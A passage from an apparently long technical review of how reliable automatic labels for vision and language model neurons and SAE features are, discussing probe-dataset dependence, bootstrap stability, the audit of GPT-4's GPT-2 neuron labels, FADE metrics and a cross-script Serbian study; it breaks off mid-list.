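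Human raters also checked the labels. They saw only the 15 highlighted patches that activated each neuron most strongly, and decided whether a phrase described most of them. In the last convolutional layer of one network, they accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of labels written by people. In the first layer, they accepted 37% and 82%. These figures cover only neurons for which raters had agreed with an earlier human label.

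When Bau and colleagues replaced the 256 neurons of a layer with randomly rotated directions, the number of distinct concepts they could match fell by 80%. In the BERT study, by contrast, random directions showed patterns as often as neurons did. An IoU score requires a match across the whole picture set, which is less likely to occur by chance than a pattern in ten sentences.

### One network explained with two picture sets

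In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) explained the same network twice, once with each of two probing datasets, ADE20k (19,733 pictures) and Pascal (10,103 pictures). Earlier work had treated both as parts of a single probing dataset, Broden. The network was a ResNet18 trained on Places365 to sort pictures into 365 types of scene.

Network Dissection gave 123 neurons near the end of the network a label from both sets. According to the main text, 60 of the neurons received very different labels, while the appendix puts the number at 69. Either way, it is about half. These are some of the pairs, with their scores:

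| Neuron | Label from ADE20k | Label from Pascal |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | plant (0.08) | potted plant (0.19) |
| 435 | runway (0.07) | aeroplane (0.19) |
| 239 | pool table (0.07) | horse (0.17) |
| 257 | tent (0.04) | bus (0.28) |
| 446 | pool table (0.19) | television (0.09) |

Ramaswamy and colleagues count the label pairs for neurons 9 and 435 as the same or similar, so differences in wording don't explain the disagreement. They also leave out neurons that received a label from only one set.

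These neurons might be polysemantic, with ADE20k revealing one meaning and Pascal another. Ramaswamy and colleagues reject this explanation because both concepts passed the 0.04 cut-off for only 7 of the 69 neurons. This check is weak because a concept can score low when it is rare in the picture set, even if the neuron responds to it. For example, the leg neuron fires on horses exactly as it does on tables, but "horse" scores only 0.026 in the indoor set because horses are rare there.

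The researchers also tried two methods that explain something other than neurons. One of them, TCAV, learns a direction in the network's activation space for each concept, much as a linear probe does. They learned directions for 32 concepts that were reasonably common in both sets. The directions detected their concepts well within each set, but the average cosine similarity between the two directions for the same concept was only about 0.08, where 1 means identical and 0 means at right angles. This comparison doesn't show whether a direction learned from Pascal would work on ADE20k, because very different directions can separate the same pictures in a space with many dimensions.

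The other method explains the network's final answers by fitting a simple model that predicts the network's choice of scene from the concepts in a picture. The concepts with the largest weights become the explanation. For "corn field", the explanation was field, plant, sky and streetlight with ADE20k, and tyre, sky, dog, water and signboard with Pascal. Dogs appear in 12.0% of Pascal's pictures and only 0.5% of ADE20k's, so the weight on "dog" may reflect what Pascal's photographers chose to photograph rather than how the network recognises corn fields. Pascal's bedroom pictures also tend to show a person or an animal on a bed, with little of the room visible, while ADE20k shows whole bedrooms.

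To measure how far each probing dataset is from the network's training pictures, Ramaswamy and colleagues replaced the network's final layer with one trained to reproduce the original answers using only pictures from that dataset. The new layer could use all the visual information available to the old one, not just the marked concepts, but it matched the original answers only 75.7% of the time with ADE20k and 63.7% with Pascal. In a similar test on a bird classifier, using pictures like those in its training data, the new layer matched 89.3% of the time. An explanation built from a short list of concepts would be unlikely to do better than these layers.

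Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that such explanations "can only be used for images from the probe dataset distribution", and they recommend choosing probe datasets that resemble the network's training data. Their conclusion is stronger than their evidence, since about half of the neurons kept the same or a similar label when the probe dataset changed, and they tested Network Dissection on only one network. But someone with labels from a single dataset could not tell which ones would change with another.

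### Changing the pictures while keeping the vocabulary

ADE20k and Pascal differ in their marked concepts as well as their pictures, so some labels may have changed only because one set lacked the right word. The method in *CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) can separate the effect of the pictures from that of the available words. It uses CLIP, a model that scores how well text fits a picture, so nobody has to mark the pictures. CLIP scores every picture in the probing dataset against each of 20,000 common English words. The label is the word whose scores best match the neuron's activations across the pictures.

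The labels were tested on the output neurons of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, a large collection of object photographs. Each output neuron stands for one class, such as "sea lion", so the correct label is known. Each label was scored on how close its meaning was to the class name, with 1 meaning identical.

| Probing dataset | Average similarity to the correct label |
|---|---|
| ImageNet (validation pictures) | 0.53 |
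| Broden | 0.39 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.37 |
| ImageNet and Broden together | 0.52 |

The network and the list of words are the same in every row, so the drop must come from the pictures. Adding Broden's pictures to ImageNet's did almost no harm, which suggests that the drop comes more from a lack of familiar pictures than from the presence of unfamiliar ones. Vocabulary also has a large effect, since similarity rose from 0.53 to 0.97 when Oikarinen and Weng replaced the 20,000 words with the names of the ImageNet classes. Output neurons are a special case, though, because training ties each one to a single class. Neurons deeper in the network may be more or less sensitive to the choice of pictures.

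*Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) reports lower scores on satellite images for each of the three labelling methods it compares. CLIP-Dissect's similarity score is 0.72 for a network trained on satellite images and 0.79 for one trained on ordinary scenes. The paper's own method checks labels against artificially generated pictures, which look unlike real aerial views. The comparison changes the network as well as the pictures, so it is weaker evidence than the table above.

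The best way to choose examples also depends on the kind of picture. Meissen, Bouzid and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Interpretation of Visual Concepts*, used a language model that can read images to label SAE features for artificial faces, tissue slides and satellite images. They tested each label with a version of the detection score, on which guessing would give about 50%. For faces, strongly activating examples worked best. For tissue and satellite images, labels based on the most extreme examples scored 63.6% and 65.0%, while labels based on a wider range of examples scored 69.9% and 71.2%. Tuning the method on faces would therefore have led to the wrong setting for medical images. One feature for pale, weakly stained tissue fired most strongly on empty slides.

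### Labelling as learning in reverse

Even when the type of picture stays the same, a label may depend on which pictures were sampled. To study this, Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, treat labelling as machine learning in reverse. Instead of searching for a network that reproduces fixed human labels, the computer searches for a human concept that reproduces the activity of a fixed neuron. Yan and colleagues then apply to labels the long-established statistical tools for estimating how well a network trained on a sample will do on new data from the same source.

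In their notation, *f*(**x**) is the neuron's activation on a picture **x**, *c*(**x**) is the probability that the picture contains a concept, and *C* is the list of candidate concepts. A labelling method picks

$$\hat{c} = \arg\max_{c \in C}\ \widehat{\mathrm{sim}}(f, c; D)$$

where the hat on "sim" marks a similarity measured on the probing dataset *D*. Network Dissection uses IoU as the similarity, but accuracy and other measures fit the same scheme. The true similarity, without the hat, is the value that an unlimited supply of pictures from the same source would give. The main theorem says that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

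$$\max_{c \in C}\left|\widehat{\mathrm{sim}}(f,c;D) - \mathrm{sim}(f,c)\right| \le r\!\left(\frac{\delta}{|C|}\right)$$

Here *r* is a margin of error that shrinks as the number of pictures grows. The division by |*C*|, the number of candidates, is needed because a longer list makes it more likely that some wrong concept fits the sample by accident. The chosen concept's true similarity is therefore at most 2*r* below that of the best concept on the list.

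For accuracy, which is the share of pictures on which neuron and concept agree, the margin with *n* pictures is

$$r(\delta) = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

With 10,000 pictures, 1,198 concepts and δ = 0.05, every measured accuracy is within 0.023 of its true value, and the chosen concept is within 0.046 of the best. For IoU, *n* counts only pictures where the neuron fires or the concept is present. With 500 such pictures, the margin is 0.10 and the chosen concept could be 0.21 worse than the best. Most of the scores in the table of ADE20k and Pascal labels are below 0.21, so the theorem is not very informative for rare concepts and weak matches. This comparison is rough because Network Dissection counts pixels and this version counts pictures.

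Accuracy isn't a better measure just because its margin of error is narrower. Yan and colleagues simulated a neuron that fires on 5% of pictures and a concept that appears in 0.1%, and estimates of accuracy converged faster than those of any other measure. But the concept's true accuracy was 95.08%, and a label that applied to no picture at all would score 95%.

The theorem assumes that the list of concepts is finite and that every picture is an independent draw from one source. A finite list excludes the free-form labels that language models write. The single-source assumption matters more here, because "true similarity" is defined relative to that source. If the probing pictures come from ADE20k, the theorem is about an unlimited number of pictures like ADE20k's. Neuron 239 could be a "pool table" neuron there and a "horse" neuron in Pascal without contradicting the theorem.

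### How the bootstrap works

Yan and colleagues also measure how stable a label is, using a standard statistical technique called the bootstrap. They draw pictures at random with replacement from the probing dataset to make a new set of the same size, in which some pictures appear several times and others not at all. They label the neuron again using the new set, repeat this 100 times, and count how often each concept becomes the label.

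The following invented example uses six indoor pictures and ten resamples. As before, the neuron responds to thin legs, and picture 5 shows an armchair whose legs are not visible.

| Picture | Neuron | Marked concepts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | fires | table, chair |
| 2 | fires | table |
| 3 | fires | chair |
| 4 | fires | table |
| 5 | silent | chair |
| 6 | silent | neither |

Counting whole pictures instead of pixels, "table" has an IoU of 3/4 and "chair" has 2/5, so the label is "table". The ten resamples give these results:

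| Resample | Pictures drawn | IoU of "table" | IoU of "chair" | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 4, 4, 5, 6 | 1.00 | 0.20 | table |
| 2 | 1, 3, 3, 3, 5, 6 | 0.25 | 0.80 | chair |
| 3 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 6 | 0.75 | 0.50 | table |
| 4 | 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 5 | 0.75 | 0.17 | table |
| 5 | 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 6 | 0.80 | 0.40 | table |
| 6 | 1, 3, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 0.50 | 0.60 | chair |
| 7 | 1, 1, 4, 4, 5, 6 | 1.00 | 0.40 | table |
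| 8 | 1, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 0.80 | 0.50 | table |
| 9 | 1, 2, 2, 4, 5, 6 | 1.00 | 0.20 | table |
| 10 | 2, 3, 4, 4, 5, 6 | 0.75 | 0.20 | table |

"Table" is the top label in eight resamples and "chair" in two. The bootstrap shows that six pictures are too few to settle the label, because the result depends on how often picture 3 is drawn.

Yan and colleagues turn such counts into a set of plausible labels. They start with the most frequent winner and add others until the set accounts for at least 95% of the resamples. In the example, this set contains both "table" and "chair". They then give a lower bound on the probability that the set contains the right concept, *c*\*. With *K* resamples, of which *k* chose a concept in the set *S*, the bound is

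$$P(c^* \in S) \ge \sum_{i=0}^{K-k-1} \binom{K}{i} p^i (1-p)^{K-i}$$

where *p* is the chance that a single resample picks the wrong concept. If 95 of 100 resamples chose a concept in the set, the bound is 99.7% for *p* = 0.01 but only 44% for *p* = 0.05. The formula also has an odd consequence. If all 100 resamples agree, the sum has no terms and the guaranteed probability is zero. The reasoning behind it supports a stronger bound, since the right concept can only be missing from the set if at least *k* resamples got it wrong.

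The formula's assumptions are harder to fix. The right concept must be on the list, which rules out "leg" in the example, and it must beat every other concept by some margin. The value of *p* depends on that margin, which nobody knows for a real neuron. The formula also treats the resamples as independent draws from the original source, but they all come from the same pictures. If those pictures are misleading, most of the resamples will produce wrong labels.

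### How stable real labels are

Yan and colleagues ran the bootstrap on three image networks. The table shows how often, on average, the leading label was chosen and how many labels were needed to cover 90% of the resamples.

| Network | Network Dissection: leading label | Labels for 90% | CLIP-Dissect: leading label | Labels for 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79.2% | 2.08 | 66.9% | 3.11 |
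| ViT-B/16 | 91.3% | 1.34 | 51.2% | 5.93 |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 27.8% | 6.99 | 53.7% | 5.61 |

Many labels are therefore unstable even when the source of the pictures doesn't change. CLIP-Dissect chooses a neuron's leading label between half and two thirds of the time, so a directory that prints one label per neuron leaves out several close rivals. Some of these rivals may mean nearly the same thing, because the count treats "plant" and "potted plant" as different labels. Yan and colleagues suggest that Network Dissection is more stable on ResNet-50 because it uses where a concept appears in the picture. That can't fully explain the difference, since the same method is by far the least stable on ConvNeXt-Base.

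The check takes little extra computation because the network has to process each picture only once, and later resamples reuse the stored activations. In one test with CLIP-Dissect, 100 resamples added about 30% to the running time.

### A stable label can still fail on other pictures

If the indoor set in the example held 6,000 pictures, with 1,000 of each type, "table" would score highest in practically every resample. "Horse" would still score zero every time, because a resample can repeat or omit pictures but can't add one that was never there. On outdoor pictures the same neuron would fire on horses, and the label "table" would fail. Resampling one picture set measures sampling noise, the variation that comes from having a limited number of pictures, but not the effect of moving to a different kind of picture.

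On their project page, Yan and colleagues describe stability as whether "a different dataset" would give the same concept, and say that they answer this question. Their answer covers only another random sample from the same source. They did not label the same neurons with two picture sets and compare the results. Their closest test used ImageNet samples of 100 to 50,000 pictures, and one neuron's label varied among "merchandising", "slogan" and "signage".

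Research on circuits, the parts of a network that together produce a particular behaviour, shows how to combine both kinds of test. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, repeatedly delete a random share of the example pictures, search for the circuit again, and keep only the parts that nearly every search agrees on. They prove, with high confidence, that these parts would stay the same if someone added, removed or replaced up to *r* pictures, where

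$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log p_{\text{del}}} \right\rfloor$$

Here *p*<sub>del</sub> is the chance of deleting each picture and τ is the agreement required. When *p*<sub>del</sub> is 0.9 and τ is 0.95, *r* is 5. Turning ADE20k into Pascal would take nearly 20,000 such changes, so a guarantee of this type does not cover a switch between them. Anani and colleagues therefore tested their circuits separately on four collections of unusual pictures. The circuits were up to 56% more accurate there than those found by ordinary methods.

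They also argue that a circuit which changes after small edits can't be expected to work on very different pictures. The same reasoning applies to bootstrapping neuron labels. If unrelated labels score higher than a neuron's label in many resamples, that label is a poor candidate for use on new pictures. Even a label that scores highest in every resample still needs to be tested on new pictures.

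Sampling noise may also explain part of the disagreement between ADE20k and Pascal, since Ramaswamy and colleagues did not measure how much the labels vary within each set. The bootstrap results allow a rough estimate. If a neuron gets its most frequent label in a share *s* of resamples, two resamples agree with probability at least *s*². For Network Dissection on ResNet-50, the average share is 79.2%, so two resamples would disagree for at most 37% of neurons on average. ADE20k and Pascal gave very different labels to between 49% and 56% of neurons, so the change of pictures and vocabulary probably contributed too. But the two studies used different networks, and on ConvNeXt-Base, where the average share is only 27.8%, noise alone could produce more disagreement than that. Running the bootstrap separately on ADE20k and on Pascal, for the same neurons, would show how much of the disagreement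 is noise.

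## A second test of GPT-4's best-scoring neuron labels

Researchers can also write new inputs that fit a label and check whether the neuron fires on them. This can test examples missing from the probing dataset, which resampling can't. Huang, Geiger and colleagues tested OpenAI's labels for GPT-2 XL neurons this way in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*. They drew 300 neurons at random from the roughly 1,700 whose labels had simulation scores of at least 0.8 (the top 0.6%). On average, a neuron fired on 64% of the words and phrases that fit its label, and only half of the test words and phrases it fired on fit the label.

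### How the audit worked

Huang and colleagues treated each label as a strict claim that the neuron has a positive activation on every word or phrase that fits the label, and on nothing else. They looked for words or phrases that fit the label but did not activate the neuron, and for others that activated it without fitting the label.

1. To find cases where the label fits but the neuron stays silent, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit the label and write a sentence around each one.
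2. To find cases where the neuron fires but the label doesn't fit, they searched a large body of text for words and phrases on which the neuron fires, kept the surrounding sentences, and asked GPT-3.5 whether each word or phrase fits the label.

They checked the results by hand and found more than 95% of the sentences valid. Most of the mistakes involved labels about spelling, because GPT-3.5 doesn't see the individual letters in a token. They used a simple program to judge those labels instead. They also removed sentences that were wrong or ambiguous.

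Precision and recall have the same meaning as for the "stop" labels. If *E* is the set of test items that fit the label and *A* is the set on which the neuron fires, the audit's measures are

$$\text{precision} = \frac{|E \cap A|}{|E|} \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|E \cap A|}{|A|} \qquad F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Suppose the test for the label "days of the week" contains 20 items that fit. The neuron fires on 12 of them, and also on 12 items that don't fit. The label's precision is 12/20, or 0.60, its recall is 12/24, or 0.50, and its F1 score is 0.55. The miss rate, the share of fitting items on which the neuron doesn't fire, is one minus the precision, or 0.40.

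Precision and recall here treat the label as the prediction and the neuron's activity as the truth. Someone using the neuron to detect days of the week would reverse these roles, making 12/24 the precision and 12/20 the recall. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) points out that published work uses both conventions, so "high precision" in one paper can be "high recall" in another.

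Recall in the audit also depends on how many items of each kind the researchers include. If the invented test contained 24 firing items that don't fit the label instead of 12, recall would fall to 12/36, or 0.33, with the same neuron and label. The audit's recall of 0.50 therefore doesn't mean the labels account for half of what the neurons respond to in ordinary text. Precision doesn't have this problem, although it depends on which 20 words GPT-3.5 generates.

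### What the labels got wrong

The 300 labels had an average precision of 0.64, recall of 0.50 and F1 score of 0.56. When Huang and colleagues paired labels with neurons at random, the average F1 score was 0.00, so the labels contain information about their neurons. Labels about the form of words, such as their spelling, had a precision of 0.78, compared with 0.62 for the rest.

| Label | Neuron fires and label fits | Neuron is silent but label fits | Neuron fires but label doesn't fit |
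|---|---|---|---|
| days of the week | Wednesday | Thursday | a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence |
| years, specifically four-digit years | 1959 | 2003 | a sentence about revamping a website |
| color-related words | violet, pink | magenta | a sentence about opening a bakery |
| reflexive pronouns related to people or entities | themselves | herself | a sentence about twisting a doorknob |
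| names of mathematicians, scientists and artists (shortened) | Einstein | Stephen Hawking | a sentence about a software engineer |

The "days of the week" neuron also fires consistently on "Google" and "Facebook" when they follow the word "on". The days it misses are ones that don't follow "on", such as the Thursday in "Thursday is usually reserved for grocery…". The neuron may therefore respond partly to the phrase "on Thursday" rather than to the day itself. This can't be the full explanation, though, because the neuron also fires on "every Wednesday evening".

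Some neurons also respond to the opposite of their label. For a neuron labelled "small or minor changes, issues or improvements", the researchers wrote pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "a minor turning point" and "a major turning point". The neuron's activations were similarly high for both. The researchers then inspected 100 labels whose neurons had fired on text that didn't fit the label, and found that at least six involved opposites. In most cases, the neuron fired on a coherent concept unrelated to the label. Polysemantic neurons would be expected to do this, and no short label would fix the problem.

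The correlation between a label's F1 score and its original simulation score was −0.1, so among these labels a higher simulation score did not predict a better result in the audit. But the 300 labels that Huang and colleagues tested all had simulation scores between 0.8 and 1, and the correlation may not hold over the full range. Labels that scored 0.8 might still do much better in the audit than labels that scored 0.2.

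### How a high score can hide a bad label

The original scores came from ten text excerpts per neuron: the five with the highest activations and five random ones. To show why this is a weak test, Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that fires only on "2000" but has the label "year 2000 and 2001". Its precision is 0.50 if the test contains both years equally often. The simulation score can only reveal the error if an excerpt contains "2001". If a share *q* of all texts do, the chance that at least one of the five random excerpts does is

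$$1 - (1 - q)^5 \approx 5q$$

If "2001" appears in 0.1% of texts, the chance that the random texts used for scoring include it is about 0.5%. In the other 99.5% of cases, a simulator that follows the label exactly would predict every activation correctly, and the label would get a perfect score. A sample would need 693 random texts for an even chance of including "2001", and about 3,000 for a 95% chance.

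The calculation leaves out the five top excerpts, which all contain "2000". A text that mentions 2000 is more likely than a random one to mention 2001 as well. If one in twenty such texts did, at least one of the five excerpts would mention 2001, and so reveal the error, 23% of the time. The argument is stronger for labels that are wrong about words that seldom appear near the words that activate the neuron.

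For the same reason, a label could score high even if it is too narrow and leaves out an entire use of the neuron. If the neuron also fired weakly on "pizza", its top excerpts might not contain that word, and five random texts would be unlikely to.

Oikarinen and colleagues studied the problem of broad labels more generally. They took concepts that matched a neuron well and added random inputs until each concept covered twice as many inputs as before. A good scoring method should give these broader concepts lower scores. The correlation score fell for 99.9% of real neurons when they computed it over ordinary inputs, but for only 60% when they used 25 top inputs and 25 random ones. They say this explains why labels with very high scores did poorly in the audit. The F1 score passed both the doubling test and the reverse test, in which they removed half of the inputs that a concept covered.

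*Improving Neuron-level Interpretability with White-box Language Models* (2024) describes the same bias in terms of the simulator's mistakes. Scoring on a mix of top and random excerpts penalises predictions that are too low more than those that are too high, so broad labels tend to pass.

Rare concepts are difficult to test with any random sample. Yan and colleagues simulated a concept that appeared in 0.1% of inputs and found that, for a given sample size, estimates of recall were much less accurate than estimates of precision. Their recall appears to be what the audit calls precision, the share of concept inputs on which the neuron fires, because only that share depends on those few inputs. It is also the measure that would catch the "2001" error. Researchers can avoid the problem by writing sentences to fit the label, because they can make as many examples of a rare word as they need.

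### Swapping a neuron's value between inputs

A neuron might fire on years without affecting how GPT-2 processes them. The audit's second test therefore changes a neuron's value and checks whether the output changes as the label implies.

Suppose GPT-2 correctly completes "The year after 2023 is" with "2024", and "The year after 2000 is" with "2001". The researchers run the second sentence, the source, and record the neuron's activation. They then run the first sentence, the base, with the recorded value in place of the neuron's own. If the neuron carries the information about the year, GPT-2 should now answer "2001". With *b* for the base, *s* for the source and *a*(*s*) for the neuron's activation on the source, the claim is

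$$M_{a \leftarrow a(s)}(b) = M(s)$$

where *M* is the model's answer and the subscript marks the replacement. The score is the share of sentence pairs for which this holds.

Huang and colleagues applied the test to groups of neurons as well as single ones, since GPT-2 may spread a concept over many neurons. They used two tasks for each of six common concepts, such as numbers, verbs and locations, with 256 sentence pairs per task. The tasks included naming a country's capital and changing a verb's tense. For each task, they chose neurons in three ways: by how confidently GPT-4's labels linked them to the concept, by how well their activations tracked the relevant words, and at random.

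Neurons chosen by label changed the output about as often as random neurons did, except on numbers, where they did better. Neurons chosen by their activations had a far larger effect in every case. In the first layer, the best 20% of these accounted for 80% of the effect of swapping the relevant neurons, but that 20% is still more than a thousand neurons. The researchers found no task in which swapping a single neuron changed the model's behaviour as predicted.

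This is good evidence against using the labels to decide which neurons to edit, but weaker evidence against the labels as descriptions of what neurons respond to. A neuron that fires equally strongly on every year would fit the label "years", but swapping its activation between 2000 and 2023 would change nothing because the two values would be the same. The comparison also favours the neurons chosen by activation, because the researchers picked them using the test's own inputs.

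OpenAI had reported a more encouraging result from a different kind of intervention. According to Atkinson and Feucht, it found the simulation score to be a reasonable proxy for its more expensive test, in which simulated activations replace the real ones inside GPT-2. They give the formula for that test as

$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[D\big(m(x, s),\, m(x)\big)\right]}{\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[D\big(m(x, \mu),\, m(x)\big)\right]}$$

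Here *m*(*x*) is GPT-2's normal prediction for text *x*, *m*(*x*, *s*) is its prediction with the simulated activations, and *m*(*x*, μ) is its prediction when the neuron always takes its average value. *D* measures how different two predictions are. The denominator measures the effect of removing the neuron's information, so a neuron that hardly affects the output can still get a perfect score if the label predicts its small effect. The swapping test requires a large effect on one specific answer, so the two results are compatible.

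### Objections to the audit

The sentences that GPT-3.5 wrote may be unusual for GPT-2, which learned from web pages. Some are stilted, such as "The dinosaur had a tiny size compared to other animals." They are also short, so they give GPT-2 little context. A neuron might fire on "Thursday" in most news articles but not in an isolated sentence. Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025) make a related criticism in *FADE*. They say that tests like this one use small sets of generated sentences that often follow rigid patterns, which makes the sets less suitable for abstract concepts.

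This objection applies mainly to the precision of 0.64. The unexpected firings came from a search of existing text, so artificial sentences can't explain them. Even if the objection is right about precision, a label that only works on web text should not be read as a claim about all sentences. The labels may already have been wrong on GPT-2's training text, or they may fail only on generated sentences. Testing the same words in sentences from the training text would help to settle this.

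The cut-off of zero is also debatable. It counts any positive activation as firing, however weak, and Oikarinen and colleagues note that no single cut-off works well for all neurons. A higher cut-off might remove many of the unrelated firings. The audit partly addresses this objection, because Huang and colleagues also fitted a linear probe to the activations, which for a single neuron amounts to choosing a better cut-off. The average F1 score rose only from 0.56 to 0.60. Random pairs of neurons and labels gained much more, from 0.00 to 0.29, so even this small improvement may have little to do with the labels.

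| Neurons per label | Neurons with matching labels | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 1, no probe | 0.56 | 0.00 |
| 1, with probe | 0.60 | 0.29 |
| 2, with probe | 0.64 | 0.44 |
| 4, with probe | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| 16, with probe | 0.73 | 0.69 |

With 16 neurons, those whose labels match the concept are hardly better than random neurons from the same layer. This fits the swapping test, since information about a concept seems to be spread across many neurons whose labels don't mention it.

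A strict test also needs labels with exact meanings, but more than 30% of OpenAI's labels contain the phrase "related to". The label "mentions of pizza and related food items" could cover all Italian food or only the ingredients of a pizza. "Sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" might or might not include question marks. A broad reading tends to lower precision because it adds items on which the neuron may not fire, while a narrow one lowers recall because it leaves more of the neuron's firings unexplained. Removing ambiguous sentences reduces this problem but leaves the vaguest parts of the labels largely untested. Huang and colleagues suggest that neurons might be better described in a formal language, such as a programming language.

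The audit covers single neurons in a 2019 model, and many of the label errors it found seem to result from polysemanticity. SAE features should have fewer unrelated meanings, so their labels might be more reliable. But EleutherAI warns that the usual scores become less adequate as features get sparser and more specific.

### Sparse features measured in four ways

Puri and colleagues tested labels for both neurons and SAE features with FADE, a set of four measures. They drew each sample of 1,000 neurons or features from a single layer and used sentences from the Pile as ordinary text. GPT-4o mini rated these sentences and wrote new ones.

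| Measure | What it compares | A high score means |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | Sentences written from the label and ordinary sentences | The written sentences activate the feature more strongly |
| Responsiveness | Existing sentences with and without the concept | Those with the concept activate the feature more strongly |
| Purity | The same existing sentences | The strongest activations occur only on sentences with the concept |
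| Faithfulness | Text that the model writes when the researchers change the feature's activation | The concept appears much more often after some of these changes |

Clarity and responsiveness use the same formula. If *a<sub>c</sub>* is the activation on a randomly chosen sentence with the concept and *a<sub>n</sub>* is the activation on one without it, then

$$G = \left|\,2\,P(a_c > a_n) - 1\,\right|$$

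A score of 0 means that the activations don't separate the two groups, and 1 means that they separate them completely. Clarity uses sentences written from the label as the group with the concept. If a feature fires on six out of ten of these and on no ordinary sentences, its clarity is 0.6, provided that a tie between two sentences on which it doesn't fire counts as half a win. So for very sparse features, clarity is close to what the audit calls precision.

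Purity avoids the audit's single cut-off by averaging over all possible ones:

$$\text{purity} = \sum_j (r_j - r_{j-1})\, p_j$$

At cut-off *j*, *p<sub>j</sub>* is the share of sentences above the cut-off that contain the concept, and *r<sub>j</sub>* is the share of all sentences containing the concept that are above the cut-off. Puri and colleagues call *p<sub>j</sub>* precision and *r<sub>j</sub>* recall, while the audit uses the two terms the other way round. A neuron that responds to several unrelated things will have low purity if its label mentions only one of them.

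These are the average results for layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B and for two SAEs of different sizes trained on that layer:

| Labelled units | Source of labels | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | Puri and colleagues | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.01 |
| SAE, 16,384 features | Puri and colleagues | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.17 |
| SAE, 65,536 features | Puri and colleagues | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.15 |
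| SAE, 16,384 features | Neuronpedia | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.17 |
| SAE, 65,536 features | Neuronpedia | 0.29 | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.13 |

Features in the smaller SAE have higher purity than neurons, as expected if they have fewer unrelated meanings. They also have more influence on the model's output than neurons, whose figure of 0.01 agrees with the audit's finding that single neurons have little effect. But the features have lower clarity. When a language model writes sentences based on a feature's label, the sentences often don't activate the feature, even though the label fits most of the existing text that does.

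The cause of low clarity is often a label that is slightly too broad. One feature responds to "under someone's belt", but its label is "belt", so a writer using the label would produce sentences about clothing. Another feature's label describes the token "self" in object-oriented programming. It scores 0.93 for responsiveness and 0.81 for purity, but its clarity is low because the feature does not respond to many uses of "self". Larger SAEs divide concepts more finely, and Puri and colleagues suggest that this makes it harder for an explainer to find the exact wording. Giving the explainer 50 examples instead of 5 raised average clarity for the smaller SAE only from 0.56 to 0.60.

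Part of the difference in clarity between neurons and features may come from how clarity is measured. A neuron activates at least a little on nearly every sentence, and it can score high if its activations are slightly but consistently higher on the written sentences. A sparse feature that doesn't activate on half of the written sentences can't score much above 0.5. The comparison between the two SAEs is fairer in this respect. The comparison with Neuronpedia is less fair because Puri and colleagues used FADE to improve the prompt that produced their own labels.

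FADE also supports the audit's main finding about simulation scores, using different neurons and a newer model. The research group Transluce had labelled the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B with an explainer trained to produce labels with high simulation scores. The 10% of sampled labels with the highest scores were only marginally better than the rest in clarity and responsiveness, and they were worse in purity. One label that scored 0.77 describes names such as "Bryson" and "Brianna". The neuron fires on such names, but also on the word "is" in certain contexts and on some patterns in computer code. The label's purity is close to zero.

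A label can be wrong because the text given to the explainer lacks what activates the feature, and a better explainer wouldn't fix this. Puri and colleagues split the Pile into sentences, which removed line breaks. One feature of the larger SAE responds to line breaks, so the explainer received only unrelated sentences and produced the label "mathematical expressions and significant numerical values". Neuronpedia's label for the same feature, "function definitions in a programming context", is also wrong, even though the examples on the feature's page show what activates it.

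The ratings also depend on GPT-4o mini's judgement. It agreed with the larger GPT-4o on 79% of the sentences that GPT-4o rated as clear examples of a concept, but on only 45% of those rated as partial examples, which FADE leaves out. Puri and colleagues also warn of a bias towards English. If a feature responds to a concept only in English, a language model might describe it without mentioning the language, though it would mention the language for a similar feature in another one. A label that leaves out "in English" could do well on an English test set and fail on a translation of it.

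## Labelled features tested on the same sentences in English, Russian and Serbian

Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, took labelled SAE features that fired on a sentence in both English and Russian and checked whether they also fired on its Serbian translation, written in either Latin or Cyrillic letters. In a late layer of Google's Gemma 3 27B, the features did not fire 26% of the time on Serbian in Latin letters and 35% of the time on Serbian in Cyrillic, compared with 7% on English paraphrases.

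The comparison between alphabets is the strongest part of the study. Karne's method of choosing features probably makes the gap between English and Serbian look larger than it is. Many of the labels didn't describe the sentence on which the feature didn't activate.

### One language in two alphabets

The Russian translation of an English sentence has different words, grammar and letters, and any of these differences could stop a feature from activating. In Serbian, a program can convert Cyrillic text into Latin letters without changing the words or grammar, because each Cyrillic letter has a fixed Latin equivalent. For example, "школа" and "škola" are the same word, meaning "school".

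*One Language, Two Scripts* (Karne, 2026), an earlier and smaller study, points out that the model's tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens, produces completely different tokens for Serbian's two alphabets. A feature that responds to the meaning of "school" should fire on both spellings of the word, while a feature that responds to particular tokens should not.

### Three hundred sentences in four versions

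The larger study had five steps.

1. Karne took 300 English sentences from FLORES+, a collection that professional translators have put into many languages. About a third are from news stories, a third from textbooks and a third from travel guides. FLORES+ supplied the Russian and Serbian Cyrillic versions, and a program converted the Serbian into Latin letters.
2. Claude Opus 4.6 paraphrased each English sentence and translated the paraphrase into Russian and Serbian. Two native speakers of each language checked that the paraphrases kept the meaning and sounded natural. They accepted 96% of the English paraphrases, 91% of the Russian and 71% of the Serbian, and corrected the rest, typically by changing one to three words.
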